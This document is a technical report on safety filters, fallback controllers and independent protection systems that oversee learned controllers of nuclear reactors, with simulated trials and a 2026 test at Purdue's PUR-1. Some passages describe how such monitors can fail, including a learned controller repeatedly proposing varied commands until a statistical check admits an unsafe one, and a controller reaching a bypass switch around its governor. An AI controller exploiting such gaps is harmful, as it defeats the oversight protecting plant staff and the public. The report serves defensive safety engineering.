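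A behaviour monitor compares the controller's commands with limits known to be safe. This is the most promising kind of monitor for reactors, because a rod speed or a valve position is a single number that simple equipment can check. But nobody can list every wrong command in advance, and a command within the limits can still be wrong for the situation. Adelard points out that conventional software probably can't work out the correct output in every case, since if it could, the plant would use it instead of the AI. A behaviour monitor therefore checks only whether a command is safe, which is easier than judging whether it is a good one.

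### Fixed limits on value and rate

The simplest safety filter first replaces any command outside a set range with the nearest allowed value. It then limits how much the result can differ from the previous command.

The simulated plant in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* limits power to between 50% and 100%, and changes in power to at most 5 percentage points a minute. If a learned rule raised its target from 60% to 120%, the first limit would cut the target to 100%. The second would spread the rise over eight minutes, giving operators time to notice.

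Fixed limits need no model of the plant and very little software, so engineers can test them thoroughly. But they don't account for the plant's condition. For example, raising power by five percentage points a minute may be harmless with every pump running but dangerous after one has stopped.

CANDU reactors have long used rules that depend on the plant's condition. In *CANDU Safety #11*, Snell (2001) describes two ways the control computers automatically reduce power. A setback lowers power gradually. For example, if the neutron flux in one part of the core passes 110%, power falls by 0.1% of full power a second until it reaches 60%. A stepback lowers power much faster by dropping absorber rods into the core, for instance when a coolant pump fails.

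### Switching to a proven controller

The Simplex architecture keeps a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, and more recent projects have applied it to deep learning. In a power plant, the simple controller could be the conventional one that the learned rule replaced.

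In each control cycle, the monitor reads the plant's state and the learned rule's command, then calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the plant within its limits after that command. If so, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it disconnects the learned rule and connects the simple controller.

The second step depends on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A state can be within every limit and still not be recoverable, because a hot or fast-moving system takes time to cool or slow down. The monitor also has to switch controllers slightly early, leaving a margin equal to the furthest the state can move between two checks.

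Suppose the coolant must stay below 340 °C, and it can warm by another 6 °C after the simple controller takes over. Only temperatures below 334 °C are then recoverable. If the coolant can warm by 0.5 °C a second and the monitor checks every two seconds, the monitor has to switch at 333 °C.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that lets the learned controller resume once the system is safe and stable. In a nuclear plant, the temperature for returning control to the learned controller should be well below the temperature for removing it, or the plant could switch between controllers every few seconds. Requiring an operator to approve the return would also give staff a chance to find out why the learned controller was removed.

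The learned rule can operate only where engineers have proved that the simple controller could return the plant to safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) enlarges this region for mobile robots by keeping several simple controllers and switching among them. Adelard doubts that most AI systems can have a conventional substitute, because they do things conventional software can't. Reactor control is a partial exception, since conventional controllers already do the job. But if the learned rule changes power faster than the conventional controller ever did, engineers have to show that the conventional controller can take over partway through a change.

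### Finding the nearest safe command

Simplex replaces the learned rule's command entirely. A more selective filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, give the usual condition for staying inside, written here with B for the barrier:

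dB/dt ≥ −γB

The left side is how fast B changes. The constant γ, in units of one over time, sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin. B may shrink quickly when the system is far from the limit and B is large, but it must not shrink at all at the limit, where B is zero.

For a temperature limit T_L, the barrier is B = T_L − T, and the condition becomes:

dT/dt ≤ γ(T_L − T)

This means that, at its present rate of heating, the system must always be at least 1/γ seconds from the limit.

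The heat-balance equation turns this into a limit on power. Suppose a small simulated core has a limit of 400 °C. Its coolant is at 300 °C and removes 0.5 megawatts for each degree of difference, and warming the fuel by one degree takes 10 megajoules. With γ at 0.1 per second, the highest safe power P, in megawatts, is:

P = 0.5(T − 300) + 10 × 0.1 × (400 − T)

The first term is the heat that the coolant removes. The second is the extra heat that the fuel may absorb. The filter then finds the power closest to the learned rule's command that does not exceed P. With only one number to choose, it takes the smaller of the two. Suppose the learned rule commands 65 megawatts throughout:

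| Fuel temperature | Heat removed | Fastest heating allowed | Highest safe power | Power after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 °C | 30 MW | 4 °C a second | 70 MW | 65 MW |
| 370 °C | 35 MW | 3 °C a second | 65 MW | 65 MW |
| 380 °C | 40 MW | 2 °C a second | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| 390 °C | 45 MW | 1 °C a second | 55 MW | 55 MW |
| 400 °C | 50 MW | None | 50 MW | 50 MW |

The filter starts to reduce power above 370 °C, and the temperature levels off at the limit. A fixed cap would have to hold power to 50 megawatts at all times to give the same assurance. With γ doubled, the filter would not act until 390 °C, when the fuel would be only five seconds from the limit at its current rate of heating. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes larger values of γ as less restrictive but more "myopic".

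A real controller can't set power directly. It moves rods, which change reactivity, which changes power, which then changes temperature. Because a rod command has no immediate effect on dT/dt, the condition can't tell the filter which command to choose. Moon and colleagues deal with one such lag by adding a second barrier:

B₂ = dB/dt + γB

The filter then keeps B₂ from falling too fast, using the same kind of condition with its own constant. The guarantee holds only if B and B₂ both start at zero or above. In the example, fuel at 390 °C and heating by 3 °C a second is already outside the guarantee, even though it is 10 °C below the limit. Moon and colleagues' worked examples also put no bound on the command, but rods have a top speed, so the condition may require a command they cannot carry out.

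The filter is designed for cases where the system breaches its first safety limit anyway. It adds a failsafe limit beyond the first and pushes back harder as the system approaches that second limit. In a battery pack, the first limit might keep a cell from catching fire, and the second might keep the fire from spreading to other cells.

Filters also have to account for limits that affect each other. *Battery thermal-safety reserve erosion by mandatory cabin ventilation in shared-cooling electric vehicles* (2026) studies a car whose battery and cabin share one cooling system. A barrier for the battery alone let the cabin temperature drift, while a barrier for the cabin alone used so much cooling that the battery overheated. A reactor filter that protected only the coolant temperature could cause a similar problem by commanding more cold feedwater, which adds reactivity.

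### Correcting targets

If the learned rule only chooses targets for a conventional controller, the filter can correct the target instead. A reference governor does this by moving from the old target towards the new one only as far as a prediction shows to be safe. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the method, which amounts to:

g = g₀ + κ(r − g₀)

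Here g₀ is the previous target, r is the target the learned rule outputs, g is the target sent to the plant, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The governor predicts how the plant would respond and uses the largest κ that keeps the plant within its limits. If the previous target is 70% power, the learned rule outputs 100% and the largest safe κ is 0.6, the new target is 88%.

Researchers have designed governors for reactors with several targets. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022) applies a variant to a simulated molten salt loop. This variant can adjust each command separately, so one risky target does not hold back the others.

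### After a rejected command

Every filter needs a plan for when it rejects a command or can't find a safe one. It has four main options:

| Response | What happens | When heat is already rising |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The actuators keep the last accepted command | Unsafe unless that command will stop the rise |
| Fall back | A conventional controller takes over and lowers power | Usually the best first step, if the plant is still recoverable |
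| Hand over | An operator takes control | Too slow by itself |
| Trip | The control rods shut the reactor down | Ends fission heating, but decay heat still needs cooling |

In the worked example, holding the last accepted command would break the limit. At 380 °C, the filter accepts 60 megawatts on the assumption that it will reduce power as the fuel warms. If the filter then stopped and the plant held that command, the fuel would pass 400 °C after about 14 seconds and approach 420 °C. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor* also describes a case in which keeping the previous target is not necessarily safe. If the plant holds a command to withdraw a rod, instead of holding the rod's position, it continues to add reactivity.

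Adelard expects most AI systems to hand control to a human because no conventional system can replace them. An operator with 14 seconds would have little chance to work out what had gone wrong, so the plant needs an automatic response in the meantime. When the temperature is rising, it is better to switch to the conventional controller at once, reduce power, and trip the reactor if the temperature does not start falling within a set time. The reactor should trip immediately if the plant can no longer recover or if the conventional controller depends on the same doubtful reading.

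Some systems let the learned rule propose another command after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can defeat a statistical check. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the learned rule isn't optimized to get past the check, as long as it keeps proposing varied commands.

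They solve this by having the filter work out the whole set of safe commands before it considers any proposal. If the set contains no unsafe command, the learned rule can choose from it in any way, and engineers can replace the rule, without weakening the guarantee. Small risks still add up over many decisions, and at one decision a second, their formula guarantees less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure over a year only if the risk per decision is no more than about 3 in a trillion. They therefore favour a fixed calculation, so that the only source of chance in the check is error in estimating the plant's state.

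The guarantee also requires that the learned rule have no other route to the actuators. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a system with a way to bypass its governor and reach the conventional controllers directly. Operators may well need that route in an emergency, but the learning controller must not be able to operate the bypass switch.

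### The GURU design

GURU combines several of these methods. The company MSBAI is developing it for several fields, and its nuclear application is a transportable reactor that would produce about 100 kilowatts of heat. Rotating drums around the core control the reactor's power. One side of each drum reflects neutrons back into the core and the other absorbs them. Because such a small core heats up quickly, the checks have to run faster than the events they predict.

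Grosvenor and colleagues divide authority over the drums among three tiers:

1. A learned layer proposes drum movements and ranks them, but it has no authority over safety.
2. A second layer compares each proposal and the state it predicts with the live state of the reactor. If the prediction error is too large, the proposal loses its eligibility.
3. A simplified physics model tests about 100 variations of the proposed movement against limits on reactivity, fuel temperature and heat removal. It can veto the movement however highly the learned layer ranked it.

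After a veto, a conventional protective system would take over and alert a human supervisor. Most of this does not exist yet:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Detailed neutron calculations | Run and checked, including a match within 59 pcm to the measured start-up of HTR-10, a test reactor |
| Controller that plans drum movements with simplified physics | Prototype in simulation |
| Detector for abnormal readings | Prototype, tested by adding disturbances to reactor operating data |
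| Transfer to the fallback and the human supervisor | Designed |
| Physics check with a veto at the drums | Designed, and still a research target |

The prototype controller has no independent check yet because it uses the same simplified model to plan movements and to score them against the limits. The full three-tier design may also be less independent than it appears, because the simplified physics takes its data from the same detailed neutron calculations that the certified limits would use. An error in those calculations could affect both the proposed movements and the decision whether to veto them, and 100 variations would not reveal an effect missing from all of them.

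GURU's results with simulated aircraft show why the veto matters. Distance between aircraft was only one of several factors in the controller's calculation. Further training raised the share of simulations that met the mission's goal from 56% to 70%, but also raised the share with a collision from 2.1% to 3.9%.

### Tight limits and wrong predictions

Tighter limits protect against more errors but leave less room for useful control. *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* (2026) measures this tradeoff for batteries with a hard limit of 45 °C. The battery exceeded the hard limit when the controller's own limit was set at 45.0 °C. Every test stayed within the hard limit when the controller's limit was set between 44.5 and 44.85 °C, and the average charging time of about an hour varied by less than two minutes across those settings.

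Adding margin would reduce power more in the small simulated core, where lowering the temperature limit from 400 to 390 °C would cut sustainable power from 50 to 45 megawatts. A plant owner who saw that loss every day would have a strong reason to ask for looser limits.

Filters can also wear out equipment. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which the command jumps back and forth near a limit. Rod drives and large motors tolerate this poorly. A gentler setting of γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, but again leaves the controller somewhat less freedom.

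The margin has to cover errors in the filter's own picture of the plant. The worked example assumes that the filter knows exactly how much heat the coolant removes and how hot the fuel is. If it does not, and the learned rule keeps commanding 65 megawatts, the temperature settles above the limit:

| Error | Final fuel temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 400 °C |
| Thermometer reads 5 °C low | 402.5 °C |
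| Cooling is 10% weaker than the model assumes | 405 °C |
| Cooling is half as strong as the model assumes | 433 °C |

Delay has a similar effect. If the fuel is warming by 2 °C a second, a reading that is four seconds old is 8 °C too low.

In the reactor example in *A Digital Twin Framework*, a reference governor was supposed to keep the temperature at one heat exchanger outlet below 890 K (617 °C). The governor correctly changed a power command that would have broken the limit, but the temperature in the more detailed simulation still went over it because the governor's fast approximate model predicted slightly too low a temperature during the power change. The framework's learning controller also trained on data derived from that approximate model. If the model misses a temperature peak, the controller won't learn to avoid it, and the governor won't stop the command that causes it.

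Better software can't fully make up for poor measurements. Wan and colleagues consider two plant states that produce similar readings but require different commands. They prove that any check must satisfy:

w + r + d ≥ 1

If the readings are identical whether a command is unsafe or useful, a check that wrongly allows at most 1% of unsafe commands must block at least 99% of useful ones. At Three Mile Island, a filter that used only the pressuriser's water level could have made the same mistake as the operators, and would have needed another measurement to avoid it.

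### Why the protection system still has to be there

A filter reduces demands on the protection system by stopping some bad commands early. CANDU experience suggests the reduction can be large. Snell reports that early CANDU reactors averaged more than one loss of reactivity control a year, and the shutdown systems stopped all of them. Adding setbacks and stepbacks improved the record, and the design target became one such event in 100 years. Meeting that target would cut the rate of unprotected events from this cause at least a hundredfold, according to the earlier demand formula.

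CANDU accident analysis does not rely on setbacks or stepbacks, because the control computers carry them out and the fault that causes the loss of control might also disable them. It relies instead on the separate shutdown systems, which sometimes trip the reactor unnecessarily. In January 2001, Shutdown System 2 tripped Romania's Cernavoda 1 after a pump failed in the system that regulates power. A later simulation showed that the setback alone would have protected the fuel. It is reasonable to accept an occasional unnecessary shutdown to avoid relying on the setback.

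A learning controller and its filter could fail together if they ran on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle. A learned program that used up the processor's time or memory could stop both. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the monitor and the simple controller on a separate chip. The learning controller and the filter then no longer share a processor, but they may still share a power supply, a sensor or a mistaken model of the plant.

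Separate hardware doesn't help with accidents that involve no bad command. If a pipe breaks or a pump stops, the fuel may overheat even if every command is reasonable. A filter can lower power if its model covers the event, but it can't replace lost water, and its actuators may be too slow. The protection system needs its own sensors and fixed setpoints for these cases. Those setpoints should stay at the values from the accident analysis even after a filter is installed.

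## Trials of learned controllers in simulation and on a working reactor

Many studies have measured how well learning controllers run simulated reactors. Few of these simulations included a protection system, so most of the trials show how often a controller breaks a limit but not what would happen next. In July 2026, three American institutions let a learning controller adjust the power of a working reactor.

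### Copying an optimiser

For *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, researchers at Université Paris-Saclay and the French reactor builder Framatome simulated a pressurised-water reactor that raises and lowers its power to follow demand. Changing the power disturbs the amount of xenon in the core, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and takes many hours to build up or disappear. A power change in the evening can therefore still be shifting power towards one end of the core the next morning. The controller has to keep the power imbalance between the top and bottom of the core within a fixed distance of a reference value, which it can do by adding boron to the coolant or diluting the coolant with pure water.

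A conventional method called model predictive control can already do this. An optimiser simulates the period ahead, searches for the boron commands that keep the imbalance smallest without breaking the limit, and repeats the search as conditions change. The search takes a lot of computing, so the researchers trained neural networks to copy its answers. They collected about 80,000 examples from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each. Small errors can take a network into states that never came up in the optimiser's runs, so they added 100 more runs for each network and included the optimiser's answers for the states that network reached.

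They then tested four networks on 1,000 new runs. The "joint" networks process all the measurements together. The "separate" networks first use separate streams to process slow quantities such as xenon, fast quantities such as power, and the demand forecast.

| Controller | Average gap from the optimiser's commands | Runs within the limit, network alone | Runs within the limit, network plus optimiser | Computing time per run with the optimiser |
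|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, small | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100.0% | 292 s |
| Joint, large | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 294 s |
| Separate | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 286 s |
| Separate, trained to keep its internal signals uncorrelated | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 293 s |
| Optimiser without a network | None | Not applicable | 100.0% | 348 s |

The network that copied the optimiser most closely broke the limit in 47 runs, while the safest network, which copied it slightly less well, broke it in 22. The small joint network had nearly the same accuracy as the safest one but broke the limit in 59. A probable reason is that the accuracy figure averages over every hour of operation, while a violation depends on the few hours when the core is near its limit.

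A thousand runs amount to about five and a half years of operation, so even the safest network would have broken the limit about four times a year on its own. Breaking the limit would not necessarily damage the fuel, but it could take the plant outside the starting conditions that its accident analyses cover.

Pairing the network with the optimiser nearly eliminated the violations. The network supplies a first guess to speed up the search, and the optimiser enforces the limit as it completes the search. The combination took 16 to 18% less computing time than the optimiser alone. The saving was largest when demand changed at the last minute, because the optimiser's previous plan was then a poor starting point. In practice, the output may go to a person rather than directly to the plant. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026)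 describes a related industrial tool that gives its recommendations to control-room operators.

Even with no violations in five and a half simulated years, the true rate could still be as high as one every 22 months, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 a year would take about 5,500 runs, or only some 18 days of computing on one machine, but this would only reduce the statistical uncertainty. The runs can't reveal an error in the equations, because the optimiser plans with the same equations that define the simulated plant. The researchers also note that they varied the xenon and the demand but never the plant itself. Their equations include no protection system, so nothing in the simulation trips the reactor when a network breaks the limit.

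### Trial and error in simulated reactors

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* gives a learning controller a less direct role. The simulated plant produces 280 megawatts of heat and uses molten salt as coolant. Reinforcement learning chooses the power targets and the pump maintenance, accounting for wear on the two main pumps. A reference governor checks each target, and three conventional controllers then move the rods and adjust the pumps. They hold the salt at 550 °C where it enters the core and 650 °C where it leaves.

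The researchers demonstrated the system on a detailed simulation because no plant of this type exists yet. They simulated a year of operation, a shorter period with frequent measurements, and the period after a sudden change in the plant's conditions. The detailed simulation was too slow to run alongside a plant, so a faster approximate model made the predictions. As the previous section described, the governor let one temperature pass its limit because the two models differed.

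The plant model includes passive cooling for decay heat, but its description lists no trip. The model also advances in steps of about five seconds during power changes, which is longer than the rods of a pressurised-water reactor take to fall. The simulation can therefore test whether a target stays within slow temperature limits, but not whether a trip would happen in time after a bad target.

Other researchers have given learning controllers direct control of the reactor. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained controllers to turn the drums that regulate a very small simulated reactor. It compared them with a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which responds to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. As the researchers added noise to the power readings, the learned controllers had smaller errors than the PID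 controller and moved the drums less. In one version, a separate learned controller turned each drum, and together they kept the core symmetrical. A single learned controller for all the drums could not learn to do this.

A PID controller is a fairly easy baseline to beat. The University of Michigan reports that model predictive control (MPC) can make a microreactor follow demand without AI, using physics that a regulator can inspect. In a project review, Kochunas (2024) describes adding a learned correction to such a controller. The correction worked, but building it required solving the original problem first, and Kochunas concluded that "Adaptive MPC is perfectly adequate". This conclusion covers one statistical method and is more than two years old, but the Framatome comparison had a similar result, with speed as the learned networks' only advantage over a good optimiser.

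### A language model that writes rod commands

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (December 2025) tests a language model as a reactor controller. The model has 360 million parameters, which makes it far smaller than commercial chatbots. It receives a desired change in power and writes the control rod movements as text. The reactor simulator KOMODO carries out the movements, and a run succeeds if the final power is close enough to the target.

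The researchers increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 simulated examples and ran 2,000 tests at each size. The share of runs that finished within 1% of the target rose from 6% to 92%. With the largest training set, no run finished more than 10% from the target. After some retraining, the model also succeeded in more than 94% of runs on a simulator that uses point kinetics. The main comparison is between versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data, so it shows that extra data helped but not that the model outperforms a conventional controller.

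The scoring also depends on where power ends up, so it would not penalise a run that overshot the target and then returned to it. Each test covers one manoeuvre, whereas a plant that follows demand makes many in succession, each starting from the xenon and rod positions left by the last.

The model was trained on examples of four patterns of rod movement, but in operation it used a single bank of rods about 95% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that it found the more reliable strategy, and they may be right. A single moving bank is also easier to analyse than two. But nobody instructed the model to prefer one bank, and an engineer who knew only the training data would have predicted different behaviour.

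The tests did not include a protection system. The researchers present the model as one possible component of a plant with separate monitoring and several layers of defence. They acknowledge that they have not tested abnormal operation or faulty sensors, the conditions in which a protection system is most likely to be needed.

### Language models above a separate safety system

Chemical engineers have simulated an independent safety layer, which these reactor studies lack. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, modelled a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and then distils the acetone. Eight ordinary control loops run the plant, and 11 independent safety functions can act when it becomes dangerous. Language models supervise the control loops in place of the operator. They can start a standby pump or change a target, for example, but they can't bypass the safety functions.

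Vyas and Mercangöz tested the plant in 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults each. They also compared ways of checking the language models' actions, including fixed rules, a trial run on a simulated copy of the plant and review by a language model.

| Language model | Check on its actions | Scenarios that ended in a plant stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 18 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B | Several kinds | 5 to 8 of 20 |
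| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 13 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fixed rules | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | A language model as judge | 15 of 20 |

A stop usually means that a safety function had to act. The benchmark also counts a run as a stop when the simulation fails to find a solution, so the figures only approximate demands on the safety system. By the demand formula, reducing stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 would cut unprotected events from these faults by 56 to 72%. In four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant running, so five stops is close to the best that single actions could achieve.

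The weakest model benefited most from fixed rules, which nearly halved its stops. Using a language model as judge did no better than having no check, although a difference of two scenarios in 20 could be chance. All four models were small and well behind the strongest available in 2026, so the gap between checked and unchecked actions might be narrower with a stronger model.

These results are encouraging for using learning controllers to recover from faults. They don't show how often such a controller would upset a healthy plant, because every scenario began with something broken. The trial runs were also easier than they would be in reality, since the simulated copy matched the plant exactly. The reaction also absorbs heat, so it tends to slow down when heating stops, whereas a nuclear reactor still has decay heat to remove after its safety system has acted.

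### The test at Purdue

Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, sits in a pool of water about five metres deep. The NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License* limits it to 12 kilowatts of heat, about as much as five electric kettles. Idaho National Laboratory, which carried out the July 2026 test with Purdue and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gives the fullest account of it in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026).

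The team linked three sites in real time: the reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho, and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. In the first stage, an automatic control loop compared the reactor's behaviour with the team's target and sent commands to an auxiliary rod beside the core. In the second stage, the team added a reinforcement-learning model that ran inside software simulating the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learned model itself as the simulator, so the two accounts leave some doubt about how the model and the physics software divided the work.

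From Idaho, the system held the reactor's power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during these adjustments. According to Idaho National Laboratory, this was the first time a control system spread over several sites had automatically adjusted a research reactor's power in real time.

The test is good evidence that a learning controller can help hold a real reactor steady from 2,000 kilometres away. The announcement doesn't give the size of the fluctuations, the length of the test or the difference that reinforcement learning made, so it is unknown whether the learning controller did better than the ordinary loop from the first stage. Automatic power control was not new to this type of reactor, since PUR-1's licence already allows a servo-controller to move its regulating rod, which makes fine adjustments to power.

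### Around the reactor's own controls

The first section described how Purdue's digital twin would become a direct controller if its recommendations went straight to the rod drives. The July test came close to this arrangement, but the commands went to a different rod. Theos and colleagues describe the route:

1. The reactor's sensors feed its own digital controller, which passes their readings to a data server.
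2. The readings leave the reactor's network through a data diode, so nothing can return the same way.
3. The digital twin, or a computer connected to it, works out a command.
4. The command goes to a separate testbed in the reactor pool, called CERVEROS, which has its own controller and temperature sensors.
5. A motor on the testbed moves the auxiliary rod.

The auxiliary rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container on an aluminium arm. As it moves, it displaces some of the water that slows neutrons, which slightly changes the reactivity. Purdue had installed and tested it by May 2023, according to Chatzidakis (2024).

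This arrangement gave the learning controller no electronic route to the reactor's three control rods or its trip settings. The controller could still affect the protection system physically, because moving the auxiliary rod changes the number of neutrons that the reactor's detectors count. A bad command could therefore cause a trip but not block one. The detectors belong to a system that predates the experiment. TRTR's *PUR-1 Digital I&C Replacement* (2017), a presentation to an association of research reactors, lists four neutron channels. When Purdue University applied to replace the reactor's 1962 instruments with digital ones, it kept the same number of channels and similar trip points.

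Because the testbed has its own motor and controller, a trip drops the reactor's rods but presumably leaves the auxiliary rod where it is. The reactor's rods must therefore be able to shut it down whatever the auxiliary rod's position. The licence covers this by defining the reactor as shut down only if it has its full shutdown margin "with or without experiments in place".

Distance adds delay to the loop. Theos and colleagues designed the twin to complete each cycle within one second. In separate tests at Purdue, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took 0.39 seconds on average, which left 0.61 seconds for calculation. Delayed neutrons slow a reactor's response enough for a one-second cycle, as long as changes in reactivity are small. If readings are missing, the twin can continue for a while on estimates from its model of the reactor. Idaho National Laboratory does not say what the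 auxiliary rod would do if the link between the states failed.

The testbed's ultrasonic sensor, which measures the rod's position, sometimes gave false readings because it picked up reflections from nearby objects. The Purdue team moved the sensor and averaged its output. A learning controller that relied on a false position could send the wrong command, but the false reading would not affect the reactor's protection because it does not use that sensor.

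### The veto in Purdue's other design

A related project at Purdue adds a check before the auxiliary rod moves. In slides from March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026) describes software that first identifies the reactor's state, such as start-up or steady power. Fixed rules then narrow the possible actions, and a learned model forecasts the result of each one that remains. A scoring system rules out any action forecast to break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

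The fixed rules offer more assurance than the forecasts, because a veto based on forecasts is only as reliable as the learned model that produces them. Theos and colleagues compared their digital twin's power estimates with measurements over a full operating cycle and found an average difference of 9.2%, which they attribute mainly to errors in control rod calibration. PUR-1 normally operates at no more than 10 kilowatts. At that level, an error of 9.2% would equal nearly half the margin below the 12-kilowatt maximum.

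Data on abnormal conditions is also scarce. To train the part that identifies the reactor's state, Chatzidakis used about an hour of recorded operation, including 400 seconds of trips. Simple statistical methods did roughly as well on this task as more complicated ones, which is a reason to use the simple ones where someone has to check the result.

### The auxiliary rod and the licence

To measure how much reactivity the auxiliary rod controls, Theos and colleagues kept the reactor running and moved the rod in small steps. After each step they recorded how fast the neutron count changed, while an operator used the reactor's own rods to compensate. If power multiplies by e every T seconds, the reactivity is:

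ρ = l/T + Σ βᵢ/(1 + λᵢT)

Here l is the average lifetime of a prompt neutron, and the sum covers six groups of delayed neutrons, each with its own fraction βᵢ and decay rate λᵢ. With the paper's values for PUR-1, T = 55 seconds corresponds to about 100 pcm and T = 10 minutes to about 13 pcm. The paper plots the rod's worth as a curve without giving a total, but describes the changes the rod causes as small. Beyond 30 centimetres of travel, each step had so little effect that detector error made up much of the result.

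PUR-1 is licensed to operate at up to 12 kilowatts, and its delayed neutron fraction is about 753 pcm. By the prompt-jump equation, a sudden addition of 125 pcm would raise power by 20% almost at once, enough to take the reactor from 10 kilowatts to its licensed limit. A smaller addition would also reach the limit if nothing offset it, but more slowly, leaving more time for an operator or the protection system to respond.

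The auxiliary rod appears to be what the licence calls a movable experiment, one that staff intend to move in or near the core while the reactor is running. The licence sets a maximum reactivity worth for any single experiment, defined as the change in reactivity from inserting or removing it. As in the worst-command analysis described earlier, if the whole rod is worth less than the maximum, no sequence of commands from Idaho can add more reactivity than the licence allows.

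The limit depends on people as well as physics, because Purdue's Committee on Reactor Operations has to approve the procedures for experiments. TRTR's *Facility Inspection Reports* (2026) records that an NRC inspection in April 2026 found that PUR-1 staff had carried out an experiment under a procedure the committee had not approved. The NRC classed the violation at the lowest of its four severity levels. The record does not name the experiment, which may have been unrelated to the auxiliary rod, but the violation shows that staff can break a sound rule about experiments.

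### A small reactor and an easy task

PUR-1 is a good place to try a learning controller because very little can go wrong. A large power plant produces about 300,000 times as much heat as PUR-1. In earlier experiments that Theos and colleagues cite, the water near the top of the pool started at 26 °C and warmed by about 0.2 °C an hour. The licence allows the fuel to reach 530 °C. Decay heat just after shutdown would be about 700 watts, which the pool can absorb without pumps. Natural circulation cools the reactor, so there is no coolant pump to fail, which rules out one common type of accident. The test therefore involved almost none of the heat problems that make protection necessary in a power plant.

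The controller also had the easy task of holding power steady, which takes much smaller corrections than following demand. Leaving xenon aside, halving the power of the example reactor in the first section would cool the fuel by about 150 °C and add 450 pcm of reactivity, which the rods or boron would have to offset. A controller able to make corrections that large could do far more harm with a wrong command, and its designers could no longer rely on a weak actuator to make every command safe.

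Idaho National Laboratory states that the reactor's own safety controls could override the learning controller throughout the test. The wiring supports this, since the learning controller could not send them commands. But neither account of the test reports a trip, or any attempt to cause one with a deliberately bad command. The test therefore does not show how reliably the protection system would have stopped the controller.

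## Showing that the separation holds

Purdue could run its test without provoking a trip because its 12-kilowatt reactor can do so little harm. The owner of a power plant would need much more evidence, which engineers set out in a safety case. A safety case is a written argument that starts from one broad claim, for example that the fuel stays within its limits whatever the learning controller commands. Engineers break that claim into narrower claims until a test, calculation or inspection can settle each.

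| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| No fault in the controller can stop the protection system from working | Traced connections, isolation tests, fault injection |
| The trip is fast enough for the worst command | Worst-command analysis, response-time tests |
| The trip rarely fails when the plant needs it | Failure records, common-cause analysis, statistical tests |
| The plant rarely needs it | Count of demands with this version of the controller |
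| The first four claims stay true | Periodic tests, control of changes, security |

All five claims have to hold. Even with perfect isolation, protection fails if the trip comes too late or the breakers stick.

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), written by regulators and technical advisers from nine countries, calls for evidence about the product, its development and the competence of the people involved. It also calls for the owner and the regulator to agree at the start of a project on what evidence the owner will produce. Early agreement is especially important for a learned rule, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards which data trained it if the developers kept no record.

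Developers usually argue that software is safe by showing that it behaves predictably and that its behaviour is safe in every function. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, AI developers can't fully follow the established methods for showing this and will need other arguments.

### Three claims about the controller

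Adelard describes three claims an owner could make about an AI component: that the plant can tolerate the component's failures, that other equipment or people can stop those failures from causing harm, or that the component's benefits outweigh its risks. Adelard expects most safety cases to use different claims for different hazards.

Tolerance requires the least knowledge of the controller, but the plant must keep running normally whatever command it receives. This is rarely possible for every command a reactor controller could give, because a long enough rod withdrawal trips the reactor. The worst-command analysis described earlier therefore relies on tolerance only for small rod movements, and on the protection system for the rest.

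If the owner claims that another safeguard prevents the harm, the owner must show that it would detect the trouble early enough to bring the plant to a safe state, and that the fault that misled the controller would not disable it as well. If the safeguard is an operator, the handover needs its own evidence. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One in which staff did not properly complete a transfer of rod control from automatic to manual, and power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

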